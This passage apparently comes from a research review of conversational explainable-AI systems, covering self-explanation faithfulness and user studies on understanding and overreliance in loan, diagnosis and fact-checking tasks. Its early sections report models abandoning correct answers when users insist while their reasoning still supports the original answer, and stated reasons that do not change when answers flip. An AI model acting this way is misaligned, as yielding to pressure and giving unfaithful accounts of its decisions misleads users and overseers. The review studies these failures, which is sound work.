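The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of two models, three tasks and three types of explanation, and fell in the other three. Training the models on the correct answers to the tasks, without explanations, improved the rate little or not at all, and often lowered it. The models therefore seem to have learned something about explaining, not just about sentiment or news. Doi and colleagues also report that the improvement carried over from one type of explanation to another. For example, a model that had learned to name an important word got better at blanking it out. They also found signs that the improvement carried over to new tasks.

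For this model, the constructed explanations passed only about 30% of the time, so the trained model's pass rate of 25.5% was fairly close to that of the explanations it had learned from. The test understates how many explanations were true, because blanking out a single word often leaves enough evidence for the same answer, as it does in the film review.

The study's setup is very different from a chatbot that explains a loan decision. The models are small and old by current standards, and each explanation is one word or a one-word edit, much simpler than a paragraph of reasons. Training and testing also used nearly the same procedure, so the models may have become good at finding words that change their answers without becoming more truthful in general.

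*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the idea to general statements, such as a model's claim that it refuses requests involving discrimination. The proposed training rewards agreement between the claim and what the model does with such a request in a separate conversation. Developers would have to watch how the agreement comes about, because a model could either describe its behaviour more accurately or change its behaviour to fit the description. Changing the behaviour would be welcome if the description was a good policy, but it wouldn't make the model better at explaining decisions it had already made.

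Mayne and colleagues suggest that developers could also use NSG as a training target. This would allow explanations longer than a single word, but it would reward whatever helps the predictors, so developers would need to check the results with predictors that weren't used in training.

### Do self-explanations survive follow-up questions?

In conversation, the most important question is whether a model keeps to its reasons when someone asks about them or objects. No published test from 2026 appears to measure whether a model's self-explanation stays the same and remains faithful when it is challenged over several turns. The closest studies address other questions, but their results give some cause for concern.

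*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Over eight turns, a user disputed a correct answer without offering new evidence. In models that reason well, the most common failure was that the reasoning stayed correct to the end and supported the right option, but the final answer changed to a wrong one. Someone who read that reasoning as an explanation of the final answer would find an argument for a different answer. The model presumably changed its answer because the user insisted, which the reasoning didn't reflect.

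In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, but their stated reasoning barely changed. The reasoning given for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning given for matching answers. When asked about the Japanese astronomer Tsutomu Seki, Claude listed the same three facts both times but reached different conclusions. Of the models tested, only GPT-4o showed a reliable change in its reasoning when its answer changed, though the sample was too small to tell for some of the others.

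Self-reports can also shift when nothing relevant has changed. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) had four models rate how aversive they found their situation. The ratings often fell after the models used a tool that didn't change their situation. Claude Opus 4.5's average fell from 4.00 to 2.55 at the next step and stayed low for several more. The models were rating a state rather than explaining a decision, so the result is only loosely relevant to explanations of a loan decision.

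Researchers could fill the gap by extending the test that Mayne and colleagues designed. After the model explained its answer, a user would object, for example by saying, "I don't think age had anything to do with it." The model would then give a second explanation, and predictors would use each explanation to forecast the model's next decision. If the second explanation gave age less weight and led to worse predictions, the model had dropped a true reason in order to please the user. If it led to better predictions, the objection had improved the explanation.

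Until someone runs such a test, a user who objects and gets a new reason has no good way to know which reason to believe. A mediator that runs tools can at least repeat its analysis, and the result shouldn't depend on how firmly the user objected. A system like LLMCheckup could show the model's stated reason and the tool's result side by side. If the stated reason changed after an objection but the tool's result didn't, the user would have good grounds to doubt the new reason.

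## Whether conversation improves understanding of the model

Perceived understanding is what people report about their own understanding, usually on a rating scale. Measured understanding is how well they do on a test with right answers, such as predicting the model's next output. Either can rise without the other, so ratings alone can't show that a conversation taught people anything about the model. For example, a loan officer who has discussed ten applications with the bank's mediator may find its answers sensible and say that she now understands the model, but still be unable to predict what the model would do with the eleventh.

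How to interpret a measured gain also depends on the comparison group. People who talked to a mediator may do better than others because they could ask questions, spent longer, or received facts that the others didn't. If the comparison group had none of these advantages, the study can't show which of them caused the gain.

Until recently, hardly anyone tested whether a dialogue works better than the same explanations on a page. *Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the research on dialogue-based explanation up to February 2023 and kept 15 studies from 1,339 search results. Those that involved users mostly relied on questionnaires or on watching what people did. Only one, by Sklar and Azhar, used an objective test. People played a treasure-hunt game with a robot that could answer "why" questions. The answers didn't significantly improve their performance,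 and fewer than a third of the players felt the need to ask. Even this experiment tested only whether explanations help, without comparing dialogue with written explanations. *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* (2023), a broader review of 48 user studies, found that people rated interactive explanations as more useful and performed better together with an AI when they had them, but took longer. Neither benefit shows that they understood the model better.

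### What users say

The best-known ratings come from TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without training in machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Each participant used both TalkToModel and an open-source explanation dashboard to answer questions about a model that predicts diabetes, then compared the two.

Most participants found TalkToModel easier to use than the dashboard (82% of the healthcare workers and 85% of the professionals), and most were more confident in their answers when using it (78% and 69%). In future, 73% of the healthcare workers and 54% of the professionals (seven of 13) said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard. The paper's summary describes the healthcare workers' response as a preference over "existing systems", but the dashboard was the only one in the study. One professional wrote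 that they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

None of these ratings measures understanding. Confidence comes closest, but people can be confident and wrong.

Ratings of single answers have a similar weakness, because they measure whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful to the model. For *InterroLang*, ten students with backgrounds in computer science and computational linguistics marked each reply as helpful or not. They found 63% of the generated rationales helpful, compared with 42% of the feature attributions and 27% of the counterfactuals. The counterfactuals did badly partly because the program that wrote them often failed to change the model's label.

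### Finding an answer with the tool at hand

Slack and colleagues also had each participant answer five multiple-choice questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with the dashboard, in random order, after a tutorial on each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a certain patient. Participants could also choose "could not determine", although they could have answered every question with either tool.

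| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |

If unanswered questions count as wrong, the healthcare workers got about 79% right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard. They and the professionals were also faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard. The professionals made no mistakes with TalkToModel, yet barely half expected to choose it over the dashboard.

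The dashboard offered much the same information as TalkToModel, and its users had enough time, but they had no quick way to reach that information. Nearly half of their mistakes came from two questions about which features mattered most for one patient. To answer these, they had to open the right tab, switch to the explanation for that patient and rank the features, whereas a TalkToModel user could type the question almost word for word.

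This is an advantage for a doctor who needs one fact about one prediction. But participants could use the tool while they answered, so the test measured how well they could look something up. It doesn't show that they understood the diabetes model better afterward, or could have predicted its output for a new patient.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. In the later 30-person study that replaced TalkToModel's conversational layer, people using the original version got only 59.0% of the questions they attempted right, a lower share than healthcare workers got right with the dashboard in the earlier study. The questions and participants differed, so a high score in one study is weak evidence of how a mediator will do with other users.

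### Choosing the best of three networks

A harder test is to have people use what they have learned from an explanation. Zhang, Yang and Li (2023), in *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, asked 120 students and staff at a Singapore university which of three neural networks would be most accurate at recognising objects in new photographs. Participants first saw five photographs, each with the three networks' labels and explanations. They didn't know the networks' accuracy on a standard test, which was 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

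All three networks gave each photograph the same label, so people could only use the explanations to choose between them. In one example, all three networks recognise a Siamese cat, but one explanation highlights the cat's head and body, while another includes part of the background. To choose well, a person has to know that the highlighted areas are the ones the network relied on, and work out that a network that relies on the background may fail when the cat is somewhere else.

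After a first attempt at the test, half the participants had a text conversation with what they believed was a chatbot, but a human expert was typing the answers. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation, rereading the explanation and the text that came with it. Then everyone took the same test again. Half of each group saw explanations from LIME, which outlines the important regions of an image, and half from Grad-CAM, which colours an image like a heat map. Participants also rated their own understanding from 1 to 7.

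| | Correct choices, before and after | Perceived understanding, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 |
| LIME, reading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 |
| Grad-CAM, reading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 |

Conversation improved both people's choices and their ratings of their own understanding, while reading did little for either. But the test was not very demanding. With Grad-CAM, people chose correctly 82% of the time before any conversation, although they rated their understanding near the middle of the scale. Apparently they could spot the most sensible-looking picture without knowing how the method had produced it. Zhang and colleagues had also selected photographs for which the better network had the more sensible explanation. Outside the experiment, an accurate network may have an odd explanation,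 and people who judged by how sensible it looked would then choose the wrong network.

The readers had as much time as the others but no one to ask and no new information. The experts could explain things that weren't on the page. About two-thirds of the 397 questions they answered were about the basics of machine learning, what explanation methods are, or how they work. A good written introduction, which the readers didn't get, might have covered many of these.

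An introduction wouldn't have covered everything, though. Several participants thought Grad-CAM's heat map showed actual heat. One asked how the system could measure it, since an animal in a picture gives off none. Zhang and colleagues admit that they often couldn't have anticipated the questions. This is a good argument for conversation, because people can't prepare answers to misunderstandings they haven't anticipated.

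### Replacing the human expert

A human expert is a much better conversation partner than most chatbots, so the result might not carry over to an automated system. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Conversational Explanations* with a chatbot called EMCEE. They started from LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles images and text, and used it to generate thousands of practice conversations about explanation methods. A second program removed statements it classified as false, and they then trained the model on the rest. EMCEE discusses an explanation that is already on the screen and doesn't analyse the image network itself.

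Sixty people took part, in three groups of 20. One group talked to EMCEE, one talked to LLaVA-1.5 without the extra training, and one read for 15 minutes. The study added two more attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. These are the averages over all four methods.

| | Correct choices, before and after | Perceived understanding, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 |
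| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 |
| Reading | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 |

Conversation still helped when the automated system, EMCEE, replaced the human experts. Correct choices rose by 16 percentage points for LIME and 12 for Grad-CAM, compared with 15 and 10 with the experts. The figures for single methods are uncertain, however, because only five people in each group saw each method and each judged five photographs, so one answer changes a figure by 4 points. EMCEE's gain for Grad-CAM exceeded LLaVA-1.5's by one answer. The overall pattern is more reliable, since EMCEE's users improved the most with all four methods.

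The most useful part of the study is the comparison between the two chatbots, EMCEE and LLaVA-1.5. Both groups could ask whatever they liked, so the difference in their results most likely comes from the quality of the answers. LLaVA-1.5's gain in perceived understanding was more than half of EMCEE's, but its gain in correct choices was less than two-fifths of EMCEE's. Talking to a mediocre chatbot seems to increase people's perceived understanding more than it improves their choices.

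Three annotators checked 30 of EMCEE's answers and judged about five in six factually correct, compared with about 72% for LLaVA-1.5. Despite EMCEE's errors, people who had talked to it trusted the explanation methods more than either of the other groups did. A mediator built on a current language model would probably make fewer mistakes, but its users would have no better way of noticing those that remained.

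### Predicting what the model will do

Someone can learn to read a heat map and still be unable to predict how a network will label the next photograph. Simulatability tests measure this ability to predict more directly.

The test of *InterroLang* had six participants, four of whom had also written the paper. Each tried to guess the labels a model had given nine texts. They saw explanations one at a time, in random order, and after each could guess or ask for another. They typically saw about four explanations before guessing. Their guesses were right 84% to 95% of the time, depending on which type of explanation they had seen.

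The experiment can't support the claim in the paper's summary that users predicted the model more reliably from a dialogue than from single explanations, because nobody was limited to a single explanation. It showed only that people rarely chose to guess after the first explanation, and they might have guessed correctly if they had.

The study also didn't test how well people guessed the models' predictions without explanations, so it is hard to say how much the explanations helped. One of the models decides whether tweets are offensive, and it is right 81% of the time. Someone who classified every tweet correctly and assumed that the model did too would therefore match it 81% of the time without learning anything about it. Generated rationales had the highest score, but they can give away the answer. For example, someone who reads that a tweet contains several insults about a person's body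 can easily guess the label.

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, avoided most of these problems. Their three-phase experiment used a model that takes details such as age and occupation and predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

1. Participants predicted the model's output for several people without seeing any explanations. This measured how far intuition alone would take them.
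2. They studied altered versions of the same people. For each one they made a guess and then saw the model's prediction, with explanations. One group got a written report containing every available answer. The other group had a chat window and clicked on the questions they wanted answered. Everyone then predicted the output for another slightly altered person.
3. They returned to the people from the first phase and predicted the model's output again, with no explanations in sight.

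The two groups did about equally well at the start. The chat group did better in the final test, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies a moderate advantage: a randomly chosen member of the chat group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

The chat group didn't feel they understood the model any better, and they weren't more confident in their predictions. The reverse happened with LLaVA-1.5. A developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the chat made no difference.

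The groups also did about equally well in the second phase, when they had just seen an explanation. Perhaps choosing the questions helped people remember the answers. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that having to decide what to ask makes people think harder, and that the report may have overwhelmed its readers.

One weakness is that the analysis covers only 107 of the 200 people recruited. Mindlin and colleagues excluded some for rushing or failing attention checks, which is normal. But they also excluded anyone who justified a final prediction by "work-life balance", a random entry that had no effect on the model. This rule removed people who misunderstood the model even after using the chat or reading the report. If there were more of these people in one group than the other, excluding them would distort the comparison.

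Participants who improved most asked more questions, especially about what would happen if a single feature changed. They usually began by asking which features mattered most, while those who improved least were more likely to start with single features. A mediator could suggest asking about the most important features first, but the study doesn't show that this would help, because attentive people may both ask better questions and learn more.

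The report contained every answer the chat could give, but the report group couldn't choose which questions to have answered. The study doesn't report whether one group spent longer than the other. The chat group could choose questions but not type their own. The result therefore supports letting people choose what to ask, which a well-designed dashboard also does, but it isn't evidence that they need to ask in their own words.

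### Changing only the interface

In October 2026, Barbu and colleagues published a comparison that comes closer to isolating the effect of typed questions. Participants used the Explainability Assistant, which accepts free text, and the same kind of dashboard that Slack and colleagues had used. Both applied the same explanation methods to the same model, which predicts heart disease, so the dashboard lacked only the conversation.

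The study was very small. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people but excluded five because their answers showed signs of improper AI use or of taking part only for the payment. The remaining five, students or professionals in healthcare fields, answered six questions with each interface.

All five participants correctly reported a patient's prediction and the effect of changing one feature, whichever interface they used. The clearest difference between the interfaces was in naming the feature that contributed most to one patient's prediction. Four of the five answered correctly with the chat, but with the dashboard all five named the feature that mattered most across all patients, and two of them said they weren't sure which ranking the question meant. The dashboard shows both rankings side by side, while the chat gives the one for the patient under discussion. Participants in the TalkToModel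 study also had the most trouble with the dashboard on this kind of question, which makes the finding more believable than a result from five people alone. But the questions for the two interfaces were about different patients, and one interface's questions may have been harder.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the chat a median of two points higher than the dashboard for ease of use, clarity and their own understanding. They rated the two interfaces equally for trust and for how likely they were to use them again. The participant with the most clinical experience gave both interfaces the same ratings throughout. In interviews, three participants asked for a tool that combines the two, such as a dashboard with a chat panel.

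The chat also caused one participant to misunderstand which model made the predictions. When asked what kind of model it was, the participant answered "gemini 3.1 flash lite", the language model that ran the chat. The predictions came from a decision tree, a far simpler program. Someone who makes this mistake may trust a diagnosis because the chatbot is fluent, or distrust it because chatbots make things up, though neither is evidence about the decision tree's accuracy.

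## Whether conversation improves decisions

A loan officer can understand a model well and still make bad lending decisions. The model improves her decisions only if she follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Tests of understanding don't measure overreliance, which is following the model when it is wrong.

Researchers often study reliance by having people decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's answer. Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this in 2023, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

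$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches to the AI's right answer}}{\text{cases where the person was wrong and the AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept against the AI}}{\text{cases where the person was right and the AI wrong}}$$

Suppose the officer judges ten applications, and the AI is right about seven of them. Alone, she gets five right, three where the AI is right and two where it is wrong. After seeing its advice, she corrects two of her four mistakes where the AI is right, so her RAIR is 0.5. She also abandons one of her two right answers where the AI is wrong, so her RSR is 0.5. She now has six right. If she had copied the AI every time, her RAIR would be 1, her RSR would be 0 and she would have seven right. If she could always tell good advice from bad, both measures would be 1 and she would have nine right.

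Explanations are supposed to get her from seven to nine. The example also shows why accuracy alone is a poor guide to reliance, since someone who copies a fairly good AI may score well but will never catch its mistakes.

### The loan experiment

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest test of a mediator's effect on decisions. In the study, 306 people judged ten loan applications from a public dataset. Each application had 11 entries, such as income and credit history. The researchers chose the applications so that the AI was right about seven of them. In a pilot, 20 people working without the AI got about 60% right.

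Everyone in the main experiment decided alone, saw the AI's verdict and decided again. The five groups, of 61 or 62 people each, differed in what came with the verdict.

- One group saw no explanations.
- One had a dashboard with five explanation methods on separate tabs, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to the application.
- One had a scripted chatbot that offered the same five methods. People clicked on questions instead of typing them.
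- One had an "evaluative" version of that chatbot, which steered people towards the three entries they had named as most important to their own first decision.
- One had a chatbot built on the language model GPT-4. People could type any question, and the chatbot ran the same methods and put the results into words.

| | No explanations | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Evaluative chatbot | Language-model chatbot |
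|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| RAIR | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| RSR | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

The differences in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), so the experiment shows neither that the groups differed nor that they were equally accurate. No group reached the 70% that people would have scored by always copying the AI.

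Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people without explanations switched 31% of the time, compared with 57% or 58% in the four groups with explanations. All four of those groups had a significantly lower RSR than the group without explanations. The evidence that explanations raised RAIR was weaker. Only the scripted chatbot's users had a significantly higher RAIR than people without explanations, and the overall result (p = 0.026) missed the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

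Much of the drop in RSR occurred without conversation. RSR fell from 0.57 to 0.29 with the dashboard, and the scripted chatbot's 0.23 was not significantly lower. Other studies also found that explanations without dialogue can do harm. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study in which people were less accurate when ChatGPT explained a wrong answer.

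The language-model chatbot was the only one whose users had a significantly lower RSR than the dashboard's users. Their RSR was 0.11, which means they gave up nearly nine in ten of their right answers when the AI gave a different one. This is the most alarming figure in the experiment, but also among the least secure. He and colleagues preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned groups before collecting data, but they added the language-model chatbot later as a follow-up, with 61 newly recruited people.

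The two chatbots differed in fluency, but their users also looked at different explanations. Users of the scripted chatbot looked at plots of a feature's general effect 13.5 times on average, while users of the language-model chatbot did so 3.6 times and more often chose explanations of the individual verdict. Some of the latter group asked the chatbot for its own opinion, such as whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, which could have made it seem like a second adviser. They also spent about an hour on a task advertised as half an hour, for £4 and a bonus of 5p per correct decision, and may have accepted the verdicts simply because they were tired.

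RSR is also based on very few decisions per person, since the AI was wrong only three times. A participant who was right at first about just one of those three applications can only score 0 or 1. Averaging over 61 people makes the measure less coarse, but the data still come from the same three mistakes, two of which the AI made with high confidence.

### What the loan experiment says about understanding

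According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface can bring about better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but the paper's test results are less favourable. He and colleagues predicted that the chatbots would improve understanding, but found no significant difference in people's ratings of it and concluded that the prediction had no support. People with explanations gave higher trust ratings than people without on one of three scales, but chatbot users' ratings did not differ significantly from dashboard users'. The abstract's claims seem to rely on small differences in averages that could be due to chance.

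In the one significant difference in understanding, users of the language-model chatbot scored worse than every other group with explanations on a measure of how well they understood the features. The measure compares the three entries that people said mattered most to their own decisions with the model's SHAP ranking, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. It is therefore a weaker test of understanding than asking people to predict the model's output. In the experiment by Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, people who could choose their questions did better at that prediction task.

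### Predicting bicycle rentals

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment on whether a chatbot helps people outperform a model they know is flawed. The 42 participants predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in a given hour, from details such as the weather, season and time of day. They were shown the model's predictions, with plots of how each detail affected those predictions. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so some plots looked wrong, such as one that showed demand rising in high winds.

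Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number after each. During practice, one group could question a chatbot built on a language model that had access to the rental model. The other could read questions and answers about how to interpret the plots. Everyone then made predictions for new cases without these aids or feedback. Finally, they answered eight questions about how the model worked and eight about where it went wrong.

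| | Chatbot | Written questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (rentals) | 100.7 | 97.9 |
| Questions about the model, correct | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about its errors, correct | 34% | 31% |

None of the differences was significant. Both groups beat the model, whose average error was 120.6, and both did better than chance on the questions. Unlike the people judging loans, these participants had been warned about the model, had seen it fail and could use common sense about cycling in the wind. But the study had no unaided group, so the practice and feedback alone may have been enough to produce these results.

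The experiment had only 42 participants, so its finding of no difference is compatible with a wide range of effects. The test statistic for average error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 10 rentals better with the chatbot to about 15 worse. Participants beat the model by about 21 rentals overall, so the chatbot could have increased that advantage by nearly half without the experiment detecting it. The results on the questions about the model are compatible with an advantage as large as the one Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues found. The experiment shows only that a very large benefit is unlikely.

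Kruschel and colleagues measured the effect in so few people that its size is uncertain. They are therefore too confident when they write that they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result because the observed effect was small. They also report that participants made only modest use of the help. The experiment therefore tested the effect of offering a chatbot more than the effect of a thorough conversation with one. The researchers call these results preliminary and plan a fuller study that includes a group without assistance.

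### What explanations add to advice

Adding explanations to an AI's advice does little to improve people's decisions, which may limit how much conversation can help by making explanations easier to use. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies from 27 articles. The studies all measured how often people chose correctly in classification tasks.

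People who had an AI's advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). That smaller difference means a randomly chosen person who saw explanations would outscore one who saw only the advice about 52.5% of the time.

Even this estimate may be too high. The added benefit was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. The effect did not differ significantly by type of explanation. It was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

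These averages combine very different tasks, and Haag did not compare conversations with static explanations. A mediator could do better than the average by matching the explanation to the question, as mediators are meant to do. But a typical benefit would be hard to detect. An experiment would need nearly 2,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding an effect of 0.09, while the loan experiment had about 61 per group and the bicycle experiment about 21.

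### An illusion of understanding

He et al. suggest that explanations might make people accept wrong advice because of the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something works better than they do. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this illusion with everyday objects. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that their participants felt they knew how a bicycle or a zip worked until they had to explain it in detail, and then their confidence fell sharply. Chromik et al. found something similar with AI in 2021. After seeing explanations, people felt they understood a model but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

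If the theory is right, fluent mediators pose a particular danger. A language model turns scores into a story that is easy to follow, and the listener mistakes that ease for knowledge of the model. She feels that she has already checked the model's decision, so she stops looking for errors. This would explain why the most fluent chatbot in the loan experiment had the worst RSR.

He et al. inferred the illusion from people's behaviour rather than measuring it directly. Their best evidence is that people who felt they understood the features better had a lower RSR (a correlation of −0.29). But people who scored better on the objective measure of feature understanding also had a lower RSR, with almost the same correlation (−0.30). If the illusion were the problem, people who did understand the features should not have had a lower RSR. The objective measure is flawed because it partly captures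 whether someone's own reasoning resembles the model's, but the result still doesn't favour the theory.

Users of the language-model chatbot tended to report less trust than the other groups with explanations, though not significantly less. A simpler account is that most explanations of a verdict are reasons for it. Someone who hears four reasons to refuse a loan may lean towards refusing it without believing that she understands the model.

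An experiment could separate these accounts by adapting Rozenblit and Keil's method.

1. Two groups receive the same results from the same explanation methods, one in plain templates and the other in a language model's prose. Only the fluency differs.
2. Everyone rates their understanding of the model, writes down how it reaches a decision, predicts its output for several new cases and then rates their understanding again. The fall between the two ratings measures the illusion.
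3. Everyone then makes decisions with the AI's advice. Half of each group does so without having gone through step 2, to show whether exposing the illusion changes reliance.

If the illusion makes people accept wrong advice, ratings should fall further in the group that read the fluent prose, and people who have just discovered how little they know should resist wrong advice better. If ratings fall but reliance stays the same, the illusion exists but doesn't explain why people accept the advice.

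### Evidence for and against

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a remedy called evaluative AI. The person chooses a hypothesis, such as "This applicant will repay", and the system supplies evidence for and against it instead of starting with a verdict. The system may help rule out unlikely options, but it need not recommend one.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses the weight of evidence, a standard way to measure how far a fact $e$ supports a hypothesis $h$:

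$$\text{WoE}(h : e) = \log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}$$

Suppose 60% of borrowers who repay have had the same job for five years, compared with 20% of those who default. The ratio is 3, so a steady job has a weight of about 1.1 in favour of repayment. A fact that is three times as common among defaulters as among those who repay has a weight of about −1.1. The officer sees both weights, which a simple justification of the verdict might not have shown her.

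In their experiments, people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI with this approach than with a recommendation or an explanation alone. However, they ignored good advice slightly more often than they did with a recommendation, which is called underreliance. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no such benefit. Decisions were no better, people who received evidence took longer, and many of them looked at it only superficially.

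The evaluative chatbot in the loan experiment also failed. Its users had an RSR of 0.26, compared with 0.23 for users of the ordinary scripted chatbot, and the two groups did not differ significantly in trust or reliance. However, the chatbot only partly followed Miller's idea, because it still showed the AI's verdict before encouraging people to compare their reasons with the model's. Someone who learns that the model gave little weight to her main reason may conclude that she was wrong, even if the mistake was the model's. A fairer test of Miller's idea would withhold the verdict and offer evidence on both sides.

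### Prompts to think first

Another remedy, called a cognitive forcing function, makes people think before they can accept the AI's advice. An interface might require people to make a decision before it reveals the AI's answer, or ask them why the answer could be wrong. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that such prompts reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but users tended to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome. A company that chooses its mediator by satisfaction ratings could therefore reject the version that leads to the best decisions.

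The prompts don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric care. In the study, three such interventions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the interventions most.

The loan experiment already included one of these prompts, requiring everyone to commit to a decision before seeing the AI's verdict. People with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the AI disagreed. Committing first doesn't give people a reason to defend their decision. Asking "What would have to be true for this verdict to be wrong?" after the verdict might work better, and a mediator could follow up on the answer by running the model, but none of the groups in the loan experiment tested this.

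### Evidence that people can check

A more promising approach is to give people something to check the AI against. Sun's thesis includes a fact-checking experiment first published in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The 208 participants saw a claim, an AI's verdict on it and how certain the AI was. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third read neither. Everyone could click to open the two passages of evidence behind the verdict.

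| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Followed wrong advice | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

Explanations didn't significantly increase overreliance. Warren and colleagues contrast this with the loan experiment, and suggest that access to the evidence helped people notice when an explanation was wrong about it. One participant wrote that reading the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic. Nearly everyone opened at least some of the evidence, whereas only 10% to 28% of people in earlier studies followed links to outside sources. Having the passages on the same screen probably made people more likely to open them.

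The experiment can't show that the evidence prevented overreliance, because every group had access to it. Explanations also made people less likely to open all the evidence, with 55% to 57% doing so, compared with 83% of people without an explanation. Participants couldn't ask questions, so a persuasive mediator that answered them might still have talked people out of their doubts.

Fact-checking also suits this remedy unusually well because a passage can settle whether a claim is true. Loan decisions are harder to check because the application can't show whether the applicant will repay. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A mediator for loans could still make some checks easy. For example, it could expose a wrong income entry by showing the applicant's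 payslip next to the figure the model used.

### Can explanations calibrate trust?

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that explanations added to a complex model after training don't reliably teach people when to trust it. They cite a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. A biased AI that gave explanations lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The study shows that the explanations failed to protect the clinicians, but it doesn't show that they lowered accuracy, because the bad advice alone could have done so.

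Afroogh and colleagues also think the problem is one of principle, because they see no way to resolve the conflict between faithful and intelligible explanations of a complex model. This is a serious objection to any short account of how a whole model works, but it has less force against an answer about one case. For example, "With the applicant's previous postcode, the model would have approved the loan" is easy to understand, and anyone with access to the model can check it.

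Other researchers reply that results depend on the design. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) tested domain experts on real tasks from their work, with heatmaps as explanations. In a manufacturing task, the experts' median error rate was five times lower with the heatmaps than with the AI's unexplained predictions. A heatmap shows experts where to look, and they can then judge for themselves. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments and estimated that people could have been roughly 10% and 15% more accurate than with the AI's prediction alone if they had used the available information well, which left room for better explanations to help.

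The sceptics are right that explanations don't improve decisions on average, though some studies have found improvements. The people who improved in those studies were experts who could check a picture, and they did not talk to a mediator. Neither the loan experiment nor the bicycle experiment found that conversation made people better at recognising a model's mistakes.

As an alternative to explanations, Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts check an AI's predictions against real outcomes and certify it for use. Doctors similarly prescribed acetaminophen for decades because of clinical tests, without fully understanding how it works. This is sound advice for a bank choosing a model, but a loan officer who knows that the model is right 70% of the time still can't tell whether it is right about a particular applicant. A mediator could help by reporting the model's record on similar cases.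 If she asks how far to trust a prediction about a self-employed applicant, it could answer that the model has been right about 85% of salaried applicants but only 55% of self-employed ones. That would give her a reason to doubt the prediction, whereas a list of the model's reasons would mostly give her grounds to accept it.
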